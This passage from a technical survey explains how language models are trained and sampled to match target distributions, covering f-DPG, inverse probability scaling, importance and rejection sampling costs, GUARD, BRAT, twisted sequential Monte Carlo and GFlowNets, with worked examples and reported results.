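Differentiating with the chain rule cancels p and leaves f′(π/p)·∇π in each term. Replacing ∇π by π·∇log π then gives

∇D_f(π‖p) = E_{y∼π}[f′(π(y)/p(y))·∇log π(y)]

The resulting algorithm, f-DPG, samples from the policy and weights each output by −f′(π/p). Changing the divergence changes only this weight. The table gives the weight for four divergences, shifted by a constant so that it is zero when p = π. The last two columns show the weights for an output that the target excludes and for one that the policy produces 100 times too rarely.

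| Divergence | Weight | p/π = 0 | p/π = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | p/π − 1 | −1 | 99 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ln(1 + p/π) − ln 2 | −0.69 | 3.92 |
| Reverse KL | ln(p/π) | −∞ | 4.61 |
| Total variation | 0.5 if p > π, −0.5 if p < π | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of the two distributions with their average.

The reverse-KL weight is infinite for every output that the target excludes, so the reverse-KL version doesn't work with a strict filter. With the reward-tilted target, the weight is the usual penalized reward divided by β, up to a constant. Standard fine-tuning with a KL penalty is therefore also an instance of f-DPG.

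The other rows differ mainly in how they treat rare outputs. Under forward KL, one rare sample can have a hundred times the influence of an ordinary one. Jensen–Shannon reduces that influence by using a logarithm, which may be why Go and colleagues found that it often brought the model closer to the target, even when they measured closeness by forward KL. Under total variation, a sample's influence doesn't depend on how rare it is.

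Kruszewski and colleagues use a subfamily, the α-divergences, that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. Their algorithm, α-DPG, gives each output the weight

min((p(y|x)/π(y|x))^{1−α} − 1, M)

with M = 10, and then subtracts the average weight of the other samples for the same prompt. Before clipping at M, an answer that is 100 times too rare gets a weight of 99 at α = 0, 9 at α = 0.5 and 0.58 at α = 0.9. Wrong answers always get −1.

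As α approaches 1, the power (p/π)^{1−α} approaches 1 for every correct answer, whatever its probability, and stays 0 for wrong ones. The rule becomes REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. When A has drifted to 95%, the powers for A and B are 0.84 and 4 at α = 0, but 0.9998 and 1.0014 at α = 0.999, so the signal that would restore B is almost gone. This explains the loss of variety more concretely than the label "mode-seeking" does.

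Clipping matters most when α is small. Kruszewski and colleagues report that α-DPG was unstable without it when α was about 0.5 or lower. They chose clipping over the KL-adaptive proposal because that proposal requires a second copy of the model in memory. But clipping also changes the objective. The limit applies when p/π exceeds 11 at α = 0 and 121 at α = 0.5. Above that ratio, the algorithm gives all correct answers the same weight, including those that the policy now rarely produces and that forward KL would promote most strongly.

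Computing p requires an estimate of Z(x) for every problem. Kruszewski and colleagues estimated it from the four answers they had already sampled in the current step, and never let it fall below 0.0001. Reusing these answers added almost no computation to training, and estimating Z(x) from 128 base model answers instead gave no clear advantage.

### Dividing the reward by probability

A proposal from 2026 arrives at nearly the same rule from the side of reward maximization. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study why a policy loses outcomes that are as good as the ones it keeps. They give each outcome one adjustable score, turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax, and follow the exact gradient of the average reward. The log-ratio of two outcomes i and j then changes at the rate

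π_i·(r_i − r̄) − π_j·(r_j − r̄)

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. If i and j have the same reward and it is above average, the more common outcome gains on the other.

We can solve this for the earlier example, in which the base model writes A with probability 4% and B with probability 1%, treating all wrong answers as one outcome. The ratio of A to B starts at 4 to 1 and grows to 39 to 1 when accuracy reaches 90%, and to 127 to 1 at 99%. The calculation has no sampling noise, and A and B earn the same reward, so the drift is another cause of collapse besides noise and narrow targets.

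Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable under this objective and that a KL penalty only opposes it. That conclusion is too strong for the penalized objective, because its optimum keeps the ratio at 4 to 1 for every positive β. They are right that the penalty must counteract the drift, and a small β may make it too weak to do so in practice.

Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability and treats the divisor as a constant. The score of outcome i then changes at the rate

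r_i − π_i·Σ_k r_k

which is zero when every outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. This is the on-policy DPG update with the baseline, for an energy-based model P = r with Z = Σ_k r_k. Inverse probability scaling therefore minimizes forward KL to a target proportional to the reward. It also relies on the missing reward-gradient term. The expected value of r/π is Σ_k r_k for every policy, so maximizing it literally, together with a KL penalty, would just return the reference model.

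Unlike the filtered target, this target doesn't depend on the base model. A and B both have a reward of 1, so scaling moves them to 50% each, while DPG with the filtered target keeps them at 80% and 20%. As with MARA, an odd but acceptable outcome gets as much probability as a natural one, unless a KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the base model.

The method also works on outcomes instead of texts. Many different outputs can lead to the same outcome, such as a final answer or a molecule, so its exact probability is the sum of their probabilities. IPS-GRPO, the practical version, estimates this probability from a group of sampled outputs. It divides each reward by the share of the group with the same outcome, then runs GRPO on the scaled rewards. For example, if six of eight outputs reach one correct outcome and two reach another, each with a reward of 1, the scaled rewards are 1.33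 and 4. GRPO then subtracts their average over the eight outputs, which is 2, to get −0.67 and 2. This average equals the sum of the rewards of the distinct outcomes in the group, which is an estimate of Z.

Counting works only if outcomes repeat within a group. If all eight outputs count as different, every share is 1/8 and the scaling doesn't change their relative weights. DPG uses the model's probability for each text, so it doesn't require repeats. However, it controls the distribution over texts and cannot equalize outcomes that have different numbers of phrasings.

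In a small grid experiment, two end points had equal rewards, but 35 paths led to the first and only 7 to the second. GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both early in training but later reached the first almost every time. IPS-GRPO reached both about equally often, although it still settled on a few paths to each.

Sinha and colleagues also trained language models on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each problem has a known, finite set of valid hypotheses. The table shows the share of valid hypotheses that appeared in the trained models' samples, averaged over five seeds.

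| Task | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are large gains on problems that suit the method well, because every valid hypothesis counts equally and a checker can recognize repeats. The result also depends on the group size and on ε, a lower limit on the estimated share, which prevents extreme weights. On the causal graphs, groups of four recovered 17.6%, hardly more than GRPO. With ε = 0.2, groups of 16, 32 and 64 recovered 43.9%, 25.6% and 42.2%. Sinha and colleagues describe a trade-off between more accurate counts and less stable weights, but that doesn't explain why groups of 32 recovered so little. The 43.9% in the main comparison is the best result from the 15 settings they tried.

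They acknowledge that counts become noisy when there are many possible outcomes. The method also does not directly apply to algorithms such as PPO that learn from a second network's value estimates instead of a group's rewards.

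## What sampling and estimation cost

The target can't be sampled directly, so distributional policy gradient estimates the forward-KL gradient from weighted samples of a proposal q. The estimate is correct in expectation, but on a finite batch it can be far off when a few samples have most of the total weight.

### The effective number of samples

Dividing the weights by Z gives w(y) = p(y)/q(y), which averages 1 under the proposal. For a filtered target with the base model as the proposal, w is 1/Z with probability Z and 0 otherwise, so

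E[w²] = Z·(1/Z)² = 1/Z and Var(w) = 1/Z − 1

The effective sample size is the number of exact target samples that would be about as informative as N weighted samples. The usual approximation is N/(1 + Var(w)), which here equals N·Z, the expected number of outputs that pass the filter.

If a word appears in 8 of every 100,000 outputs, it takes 12,500 draws on average to get one output that contains it, and the variance of the weights is 12,499. A batch of 2,048 samples has an 85% chance of containing no such output. Estimating Z with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 outputs that contain the word, or 1.25 million draws.

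Distributional constraints can require far fewer samples. In the target with 50% women, a biography of a woman has a weight of 6.8 and any other biography 0.54. The mean squared weight is 3.65, so 20,000 samples from the base model are about as useful for estimation as 5,500 from the target.

### Why the cost grows exponentially

The variance can overstate the cost, because rare, huge weights can dominate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of samples required is roughly

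N ≈ exp(KL(p‖q))

The rule of drawing about exp(KL) samples holds when log(p/q) stays close to its average under the target p. If it typically varies by s, exp(KL + O(s)) samples are enough and exp(KL − O(s)) are too few. When the target is the original model a restricted to outputs that pass a filter, and q = a, log(p/q) equals −log Z for every passing output, where Z is the probability that an output from a passes. There is no variation, so the threshold is 1/Z samples. With a hundredth of that number, there is about a 1% chance of drawing any passing output, and if none is drawn, the estimate of Z is 0.

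Reaching the threshold doesn't make an estimate precise. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that Chatterjee and Diaconis bound the average error by a term that shrinks as the inverse fourth root of the sample size. Guaranteeing a 10% error with this bound takes 10,000 times the threshold, though Chatterjee and Diaconis say their bounds may not be tight. For a filter, the variance formula gives only about 100 times the threshold.

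The KL divergence and the variance of the weights are related by the inequality exp(KL(p‖q)) ≤ 1 + Var(w). Both sides equal 1/Z for a filter, but for the biographies the left side is 1.91 and the right side is 3.65. On an infinite set of outputs, the variance can be infinite even when the KL divergence is finite. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) therefore proposes an effective sample size based on KL, which divides N by the exponential of the divergence between the normalized weights and equal weights. By this measure, the 20,000 biographies are equivalent to about 10,500 target samples, compared with 5,500 when the variance is used.

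Measuring a rare feature of the target takes more draws. The relevant divergence is then the one from the target restricted to outputs with that feature. For a filter, this gives a threshold of 1/(Z·s) draws, where s is the feature's share of the target. If Z is 0.001 and 1% of the target's texts have the feature, the threshold is 100,000 draws. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) studies this case and closes a gap between the original upper and lower bounds.

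Longer outputs require more samples because the KL divergence of a whole output is the sum of its expected next-token divergences. Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate this with coin flips. If the proposal's coin shows heads 50% of the time and the target's 70%, each flip adds 0.082 nats to the divergence. A sequence of 100 flips then requires about 3,700 samples, and one of 1,000 flips about 5·10³⁵. A calculation based on variance would give 2.8 million samples for 100 flips.

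Text length affects the number of draws needed only to the extent that differences between the model and the target accumulate over the text. If the filter requires the word "amazing" somewhere, longer texts take fewer draws because they are more likely to contain it. Longer texts take more draws when every sentence has to pass the filter. If each sentence independently passes 90% of the time, a text of 100 sentences passes about once in 38,000 draws.

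### Estimating Z and the distance to the target

The samples y₁, …, y_N from the proposal can also measure how well training has gone. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, use estimators of this form:

Ẑ = (1/N) Σⱼ P(yⱼ)/q(yⱼ)

KL(p‖π) ≈ −log Ẑ + (1/N) Σⱼ (P(yⱼ)/(Ẑ·q(yⱼ)))·log(P(yⱼ)/π(yⱼ))

TVD(p, π) ≈ (1/2N) Σⱼ |P(yⱼ)/(Ẑ·q(yⱼ)) − π(yⱼ)/q(yⱼ)|

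where TVD is the total variation distance. Each formula replaces a sum over all outputs with an average over samples.

The estimate of Z is unbiased. Eikema and colleagues also describe their estimators of the two distances as unbiased, but that would require knowing Z exactly. Dividing by an estimate of Z from the same samples introduces a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Taking the logarithm adds another bias, because log Ẑ is on average below log Z. Sequential Monte Carlo methods can tighten this lower bound.

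For a filter with π = q = a, the KL estimate reduces to −log Ẑ, and its bias is roughly Var(w)/(2N). If 20 samples are expected to pass the filter, the bias is 0.025 nats, which is harmless. If only 2 are expected to pass, there is a 14% chance that none do, which leaves the estimate undefined.

A missing mode can do far more damage. Suppose a mode has 10% of the target's probability but only a millionth of the policy's, and the policy gets the relative probabilities of all other outputs right. The true forward KL is 1.06 nats and the true TVD is 0.1. If we draw 10,000 samples from the policy, there is a 99% chance that none comes from the missing mode. In that case, every sampled output has P/π = 0.9·Z, so Ẑ = 0.9·Z and both estimated distances are exactly 0. The effective sample size is 10,000, the maximum, because all the weights are equal, so it doesn't reveal the problem either.

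Chatterjee and Diaconis show that this kind of failure is hard to detect. A common check estimates the variance of the result from the samples and stops sampling once that estimate is small. They prove that, however hard the problem is, this check will with high probability pass by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance. Their bound on that size is astronomically large, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the check fails at practical sample sizes. But they also ran the coin example with up to a million draws, and the estimated error stayed fairly small even when the true error was not.

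They suggest monitoring the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, and taking a value below 0.01 as a sign of convergence. For a filter with base-model proposals, this means waiting for more than 100 accepted samples. They also give an example in which the check fails. One point out of many holds half of the target's probability, and the proposal is uniform, so all the weights are equal until a sample lands on that point. The check fails in the same way for the lost mode.

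Estimating Z with a second proposal can reveal a mode that the policy misses. If the base model still produces that mode, an estimate of Z from base-model samples will be about 11% higher than one from policy samples. Detecting this gap requires a standard error of around 5% on the base-model estimate, which takes 400 hits. At Z = 0.001, that is 400,000 draws, which is practical for one final evaluation but not for every training step.

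### When every prompt has its own Z

With many prompts, each Z(x) has to be estimated from a small group of sampled answers. If 5% of a prompt's answers are correct, a group of 8 contains no correct answer 66% of the time. The estimate Ẑ(x) is then 0, and the group provides no information about which answers to make more likely.

Even when a group does contain a correct answer, its estimate of Z(x) is poor. One correct answer out of 8 gives 12.5% instead of 5%, so the answer gets a weight p/π of 8 instead of 20. In any group of K answers with at least one correct, the estimated weights add up to exactly K. At the start of training, the expected gradient for the prompt is therefore the exact one multiplied by

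1 − (1 − Z(x))^K

which is the base model's pass@K. With K = 8, this factor is 0.34 for a prompt with a 5% pass rate and 0.996 for one with a 50% pass rate. The exact method would give both prompts equal weight. The practical version of MaxRL weights prompts by the same factor, so estimating Z(x) from a small group moves distribution matching towards MaxRL.

The group estimate also limits every weight to K, since an answer's own P/π is part of the sum that defines Ẑ(x). With K = 8, an answer that is 100 times too rare under the policy gets a weight of at most 8. Estimating Ẑ(x) separately from base-model answers removes this limit, but the estimate is still unreliable on hard prompts. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a sample of 128 answers contains no correct one 88% of the time.

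A floor on Ẑ(x) prevents division by zero and enormous weights, but it gives correct answers to the hardest prompts too little weight. If the true Z(x) is 0.001 and the floor is 0.01, every correct answer gets a tenth of its proper weight. The floor of 0.0001 that Kruszewski and colleagues used is much milder.

Their limit of 10 on the weights mainly slows the recovery of answers that the policy has almost lost. If the policy can represent the target, training still settles there. All the weights equal 1 at the target, so the limit has no effect, and no other policy that covers the target gives every output the same weight. If the policy cannot represent the target, the limit changes which approximation training settles on.

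### Sampling the target after training

A trained policy q only approximates the target P, but we can correct its outputs at generation time by using it as a proposal. Classical rejection sampling draws y from q and keeps it with probability P(y)/(κ·q(y)), where κ is at least the maximum of P/q. The samples it keeps follow the target exactly. For two large neural networks, however, that maximum is unknown and may be enormous.

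Eikema and colleagues drop the requirement that κ be an upper bound. Their quasi-rejection sampling (QRS) keeps each draw with probability

min(1, P(y)/(κ·q(y)))

The accepted samples follow the distribution proportional to min(P(y), κ·q(y)). This distribution matches the target's relative probabilities wherever P/q is at most κ, and gives too little probability to outputs where P/q is higher. Its total variation distance from the target is at most the probability the target assigns to those outputs. Raising κ brings the distribution closer to the target but lowers the acceptance rate.

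If a filtered target gives text A a probability of 80% and text B 20%, and the policy produces A 95% of the time and B 5%, the weights p/π are 0.84 for A and 4 for B.

| κ/Z | Acceptance rate | Share of B | TVD from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 100% | 5.0% | 0.150 |
| 1 | 85% | 5.9% | 0.141 |
| 2 | 45% | 11.1% | 0.089 |
| 3 | 32% | 15.8% | 0.042 |
| 4 | 25% | 20.0% | 0 |

In this case, perfect sampling takes four draws per text. It would take a thousand if B were a thousand times too rare under the policy.

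The method also works when P/q has no upper bound. Eikema and colleagues approximated a Poisson distribution with mean 11 by sampling from one with mean 10. They accepted a quarter of the draws and got a TVD below 0.0001.

They then applied QRS to GPT-2. Only about 1 in 10,000 samples from the base model contains "Wikileaks", so filtering is exact but discards nearly every sample. The best proposal they tested was a policy trained with DPG, which reached a very low TVD at a higher acceptance rate. Prompting with text that mentioned Wikileaks also produced usable proposals without training, though some prompts worked much better than others.

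When the target was biographies of scientists, half of them women, the DPG policy wrote about scientists 69.0% of the time and about women 27.3% of the time. Accepting one draw in ten raised these shares to 99.7% and 44.8%, and accepting one in a thousand gave 99.8% and 49.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the first tenfold increase in sampling, and the next hundredfold increase added less than five points to either share. But at an acceptance rate of one in ten, the TVD from the target was still 0.27, which means that more than a quarter of the probability was misplaced even though the constraints were nearly satisfied.

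A third task started from a poor proposal. Eikema and colleagues produced paraphrases by translating sentences into German and back, and defined the target with a filter for similarity in meaning. When one draw in 100,000 was accepted, the TVD was near 0 for one sentence, 0.20 for another and 0.42 for a third. These figures are also estimated from the proposal's samples, so the true distances could be larger if the proposal almost never produces some part of the target.

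### Editing a text step by step

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods do not need a proposal that resembles the whole target. The most common one, Metropolis–Hastings, starts from some text y, proposes a changed text y′ with probability q(y′|y), and accepts the change with probability

min(1, P(y′)·q(y|y′) / (P(y)·q(y′|y)))

Otherwise it keeps y and proposes another text. Z cancels from the ratio. If the chain can reach every text that has nonzero probability under the target, its distribution approaches the target as the number of steps grows.

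Small steps are a poor way to explore text. To change "San Francisco" into "New York" one word at a time, the chain has to pass through "New Francisco" or "San York". If these are 10,000 times less probable than either city, the chain accepts the first change about once in 10,000 attempts. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) points out that random changes have an acceptance rate near zero because almost all strings of words are nonsense. Gibbs sampling avoids rejections by drawing each word from its exact distribution given all the others, but with an ordinary language model this requires comparing every word in the vocabulary at every step.

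*Mix and Match* (2022) gets better suggestions from BERT, a network trained to fill in missing words. It masks one position, has BERT propose a replacement and applies a Metropolis–Hastings test. *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) criticizes earlier samplers like this for changing only one token at a time and for requiring a length chosen in advance. A chain with a fixed length can never reach texts of any other length. The paper's sampler lets the length vary, and it sampled the target more accurately than single-token methods on two tasks.

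An error in the acceptance rule can also make a chain converge to the wrong distribution, which a longer run would not correct. Suppose we propose A 95% of the time and B 5%, regardless of the current text, for the target with 80% A and 20% B. With the full rule, the chain produces B 20% of the time. If we leave out the two q terms, it produces B only 1.3% of the time, because the rule no longer corrects for how much more often we propose A.

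Proposals that ignore the current text, such as draws from a trained policy, avoid the small steps of local edits. Eikema and colleagues found that chains with local edits gave much worse results than methods that propose whole texts, with similar amounts of computation. But a chain can get stuck even with whole-text proposals. If the current text has the highest weight, p/q = 100, the chain outputs it for about 100 steps in a row on average. QRS gives independent samples and an estimate of its own error, which a Markov chain usually doesn't provide.

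### A trained proposal with a filter behind it

GUARD, introduced in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024), is a simpler procedure for strict filters. It trains a policy towards the filtered target, then draws from it until an output passes. Every output it returns satisfies the filter, which training alone cannot guarantee because a standard language model never gives any token a probability of exactly zero.

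Blocking forbidden words during generation satisfies some filters but distorts the distribution. Suppose a model begins with "not" or "very" equally often, then writes "bad" 90% of the time after "not" and 10% of the time after "very". Among the base model's outputs without "bad", 10% begin with "not". If we instead block "bad" only when the model picks the second word, 50% of outputs begin with "not".

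Kim and colleagues also prove that no general method can turn a filtered target into an efficient autoregressive model. The proof assumes P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. A base model could write out such a problem followed by a guess at the solution, and a filter could keep only the correct guesses. An autoregressive model of the target would then give a problem positive probability only if it has a solution. Computing that probability would be a quick way to find out whether a solution exists, which the conjecture rules out. The theorem concerns exact matching in the worst case, so it doesn't rule out good approximations for everyday filters.

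GUARD doesn't try to correct the proportions of the outputs that pass. Its results follow π⁺, the policy restricted to acceptable outputs, and the identity that showed what MaxRL omits now gives the cost of the whole procedure:

KL(p‖π) = KL(p‖π⁺) − log ρ

where ρ is the acceptance rate. Neither term on the right can be negative, so the forward KL limits both the remaining distortion and the number of draws. At a forward KL of 1 nat, for example, the acceptance rate is at least 37%. This is a practical argument for forward KL.

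The experiments used two filters that the base models rarely passed. The first required the word "amazing", which appeared in 0.23% of Gemma-2B's 30-token texts. After training, GUARD accepted 41.6% of draws. The second filter required a version of GPT-2 to write a very positive last sentence for a story with a negative opening. Training raised the acceptance rate there from 0.5% to 30.6%.

Training also takes samples and computation. In the first task, Kim and colleagues compared methods at a budget of 800,000 training samples. The trained policy saves about 433 draws per accepted text, so it makes up for the training samples after roughly 1,850 texts, not counting the computation for the training updates. For fewer texts, it is better to filter the base model's outputs, which also gives the exact target.

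Prompting for the word "amazing" produced a high acceptance rate immediately, so it seems to avoid this overhead, but the texts that passed were far from the target. The table shows two measures of how similar each method's texts were to one another in the "amazing" task.

| Source of the texts | Shared four-word sequences (Self-BLEU) | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Exact target | 0.057 | 0.365 |
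| DPG policy with filter | 0.067 | 0.372 |
| Prompted model with filter | 0.193 | 0.488 |

The prompted model also tended to put "amazing" near the beginning, while in the target the word was spread fairly evenly throughout. Prompting was more useful as a starting point for DPG. Kim and colleagues used the prompted model as the first proposal, which avoided the early phase when almost no samples pass. This version gave both a higher acceptance rate and a lower KL(p‖π⁺) than any version they trained on filtered base-model samples.

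They also tried a Markov chain with the trained policy as its proposal and reported that it converged very slowly. Each move takes at least as much computation as one run of GUARD.

### Targets that keep the weights small

All of these costs come from a target that is far from the proposal. One way to reduce them is to move the target closer. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BRAT*, define a new target in each round of training from the policy q that generated the round's samples:

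H(y|x) = q(y|x)·(1 + δ·A(x, y))

A is a rescaled reward between −1 and 1 that averages zero under q, and δ is a number between 0 and 1. The probabilities in H therefore sum to one without a partition function. Every output's weight H/q lies between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, so the variance of the weights is at most δ². Zhou and colleagues show that their idealized objective minimizes the forward KL from H to the new policy.

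For a prompt with a 5% pass rate, A is 1 for a correct answer and about −0.05 for a wrong one. With δ = 0.8, a correct answer gets a weight of 1.8 and a wrong one 0.96, so the effective sample size is 97% of N, compared with 5% for the filtered target. But the target moves only a short distance in each round. Accuracy can rise from 5% to 9% in the first round, and passing 50% takes four rounds even if the model fits each target exactly.

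Smaller weights don't make correct answers more common, so two thirds of groups of 8 samples still contain none, and BRAT makes no update from those groups. As with MaxRL, the target also isn't defined in terms of the base model, so nothing restores the original mix of correct answers once it has drifted.

Zhou and colleagues designed the method for training several times on the same samples, which reduces the amount of generation needed but risks overfitting. They computed an update from 16 answers per prompt and measured how well its changes in log-probability aligned with those implied by the reward. On 48 other answers to the same prompts, the alignment was only about a ninth as high, a result that held for three base models. Most of the update was therefore specific to the sampled answers. Bounded weights do not remove this error, but they limit how much repeated training can amplify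 it.

The practical algorithm applies the bound to tokens instead of whole answers. If δ is 0.8, a token in a correct answer loses half its weight when it has become 40% more probable and all of it at 80%. This doesn't keep the ratio for the whole answer below the intended limit of 1.8. If each of 100 tokens becomes 1% more probable, the answer becomes 2.7 times as probable. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees for whole answers do not automatically carry over to the token version.

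They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, with four passes over each batch and three seeds per method. Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 24.3% to 40.9% with BRAT, compared with 38.9% for AsymRE, an unclipped alternative, and 38.0% for a variant of GRPO. When every problem counted equally, BRAT led AsymRE by 0.9 points, which is less than the variation between AsymRE's seeds. The ablations give clearer evidence for the bound, because training with four passes collapsed without the declining token weights. None of the competing methods was fitted to a fixed target such as the filtered one, so the experiments do not show whether using weights that take less computation is worth losing the base model's proportions.

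## Sampling step by step and learning the sampler

Importance sampling and rejection sampling weight a text only after it is finished, even if its first words already rule out an acceptable ending. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) weights unfinished texts, so that more computation goes to the promising ones. Generative flow networks shift computation from sampling to training by fitting a policy to an equation that only the target satisfies. Both methods depend on how much of the target's probability falls on texts that begin with a given prefix, which a base model doesn't compute.

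### Weighting unfinished texts

Write the energy-based model as P(y) = a(y)·g(y), where g is 1 or 0 for a filter and exp(r/β) for the reward-tilted target. For a prefix h, the optimal twist function is the average of g over the base model's ways of completing h:

ψ*(h) = E_{y∼a}[g(y) | y begins with h]

With a filter, the optimal twist for a prefix h is the probability that the base model produces an acceptable text if it continues from h. For the empty prefix, this probability is Z. The optimal twist is usually impractical to compute, so a neural network approximates it with ψ.

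*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, by Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), applies SMC with learned twists to text. The procedure keeps K partial outputs and repeats three steps:

1. Extend each prefix h by one token v, drawn from a proposal q.
2. Give the longer prefix hv the weight w = (a(v|h)/q(v|h)) · ψ(hv)/ψ(h).
3. Draw K prefixes from the current ones with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and continue from those.

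At the last token, the true factor g(y) replaces ψ(hv). Multiplying together the average weights from all steps gives an unbiased estimate of Z, however bad the twists are. Worse twists make the estimate noisier and the finished texts follow the target less closely.

Suppose a base model writes two letters, each A or B with probability 0.5, and the filter accepts only AB. Then Z is 0.25. The optimal twist is 0.5 after A, because half of the continuations succeed, and 0 after B. The sampler starts with eight empty outputs, a twist of 1 for the empty prefix and the base model as the proposal. On average, four outputs begin with A and get a weight of 0.5, while the other four begin with B and get a weight of 0. Resampling then drops every B and leaves eight copies of A. After the second letter, AB has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and AA a weight of 0. The expected average weights at the two steps are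 0.25 and 1, and their product equals Z. On average, half of the finished strings are acceptable, compared with a quarter without resampling.

The advantage grows quickly with string length. If the filter accepts only one particular 20-letter string, Z is about one in a million, and 100 complete draws from the base model have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including that string. With optimal twists and K = 100, about half of the prefixes survive each step, so around 50 of the finished strings are correct. SMC also estimates Z in this example with a standard error of about 47%.

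The twists can also guide the choice of each token. The best proposal for a single step is

q(v|h) ∝ a(v|h)·ψ(hv)

which requires a twist value for every token in the vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues design the twist network so that it can produce all of these values at once. In the two-letter example, this proposal writes AB every time. With optimal twists it is an exact autoregressive model of the target, so the difficulty has moved into computing ψ*. The hardness theorem of Kim and colleagues therefore applies to optimal twists too, and no general method can compute them efficiently for every filter.

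Resampling copies prefixes, so the finished texts from one run often share their opening words. Getting independent texts requires separate runs.

### Learning the twists with forward KL

For each length t, a twist function defines an intermediate target m_t(h), proportional to a(h)·ψ(h). With the optimal twist, m_t(h) is the share of the target's texts that begin with h. Contrastive twist learning fits all the lengths together by minimizing

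Σ_t KL(p_t‖m_t)

where p_t is the target's true distribution over prefixes of length t. Zhao and colleagues chose forward KL because the two possible errors have unequal costs. If a twist is too high, SMC wastes some computation on a bad prefix. If it is too low, SMC may drop a prefix that leads to good texts, and later steps cannot bring it back.

The update follows the gradient

E_{h∼p_t}[∇log ψ(h)] − E_{h∼m_t}[∇log ψ(h)]

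which raises the twist on prefixes from the target and lowers it on prefixes from the current intermediate target. If the twists for A and B start out equal in the example, every prefix from the target is A, but the intermediate target is split evenly. The gradient is then +0.5 for log ψ(A) and −0.5 for log ψ(B).

The first average requires samples from the target, which we don't have. Rejection sampling supplies them if the filter accepts often enough. Otherwise Zhao and colleagues use weighted samples from SMC itself, with weights that depend on the true g. Filling a gap in a text is easier because if the base model writes 25 tokens, the first 15 are an exact sample from the distribution of openings given the last 10.

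### Bounds on log Z from both sides

The logarithm of the SMC estimate Ẑ is on average below log Z, which gives a lower bound. Zhao and colleagues add an upper bound that requires one exact sample from the target. They place this sample among the K partial outputs and keep at least one copy of it at every resampling step. The average of log Ẑ is then at least log Z. For the AB filter without resampling, where log Z is −1.39, the upper bound falls from −0.52 with K = 2 to −1.37 with K = 100.

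With log Z pinned down, we can estimate the distance between a policy and its target in both directions:

KL(π‖p) = E_π[log(π/P)] + log Z

KL(p‖π) = E_p[log(P/π)] − log Z

The second formula averages over exact target samples, so it can reveal a mode that the policy has lost. The mode in the earlier example has 10% of the target's probability and a millionth of the policy's. Samples from the policy almost never include it, but 100 texts from the target contain about ten examples. The method therefore works best where exact samples are available but take a lot of compute to draw, since it needs them only for evaluation.

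The gap between the two bounds also limits the error of SMC. If we draw one finished text from a run with probability proportional to its weight, the forward and reverse KL between that text's distribution and the target sum to at most this gap.

Zhao and colleagues first tried these tools on TinyStories, a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The filter accepted only stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic, and finding one by rejection could take hundreds of thousands of samples. Plain importance sampling from the base model usually found none. SMC with learned twists and the base model as the proposal gave tight bounds on log Z once K was large enough, and drawing tokens from the twist-based proposal instead required a K orders of magnitude smaller. With that proposal, resampling made no visible difference.

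They then compared single samples from several methods on softer targets. The toxicity target weighted each story by the classifier's probability, and the sentiment target did the same for one-star reviews written by GPT-2 Medium. The infilling target was a distribution over 15 tokens that lead into a given 10. In this comparison, PPO minimizes reverse KL and DPG minimizes forward KL. Each cell shows reverse KL, then forward KL, in nats.

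| Method | Toxicity | Sentiment | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |

On toxicity, PPO had the lowest reverse KL and the highest forward KL of the three, as expected from their objectives. On the other two tasks, DPG was closer to the target than PPO on both KL measures. The sentiment result is uncertain because PPO's reverse KL has a standard error of 0.31. In infilling, DPG could train on exact target samples, whereas PPO used only its own. DPG's large lead there shows the value of exact samples more than the value of forward KL.

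Three older ways of learning twists did worse than the contrastive method on toxicity and sentiment. One of them, which trains a classifier to tell target prefixes from base-model prefixes, did slightly better than the contrastive method on infilling.

### A balance condition instead of weights

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) are policies that build an object step by step and should produce each object with probability proportional to a given score. Researchers developed them to find varied candidates in scientific discovery, such as biological sequences. The name comes from an analogy with water flowing through pipes. An amount Z enters at the empty output and splits at every token, and an amount P(y) should reach each finished text y. The flow through a prefix h is a(h)·ψ*(h), the base probability times the optimal twist. In the AB example, 0.25 enters and all of it passes through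 A.

A text written from left to right has only one path leading to it, so the condition for a correct policy is simply Z(x)·π(y|x) = P(y|x). Trajectory balance turns this into a loss:

(log Z_φ(x) + log π(y|x) − log P(y|x))²

Here a small network with parameters φ predicts log Z for each prompt, and training adjusts it together with the policy. If the loss is zero for every output, then π = P/Z_φ, and since the policy's probabilities sum to one, Z_φ must equal Z. The loss is infinite for outputs with P = 0, so a strict filter must be softened first.

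If the samples come from the policy and we treat them as fixed when differentiating, the average gradient is

2·E_π[(log Z_φ + log(π/P))·∇log π] = 2·∇KL(π‖p)

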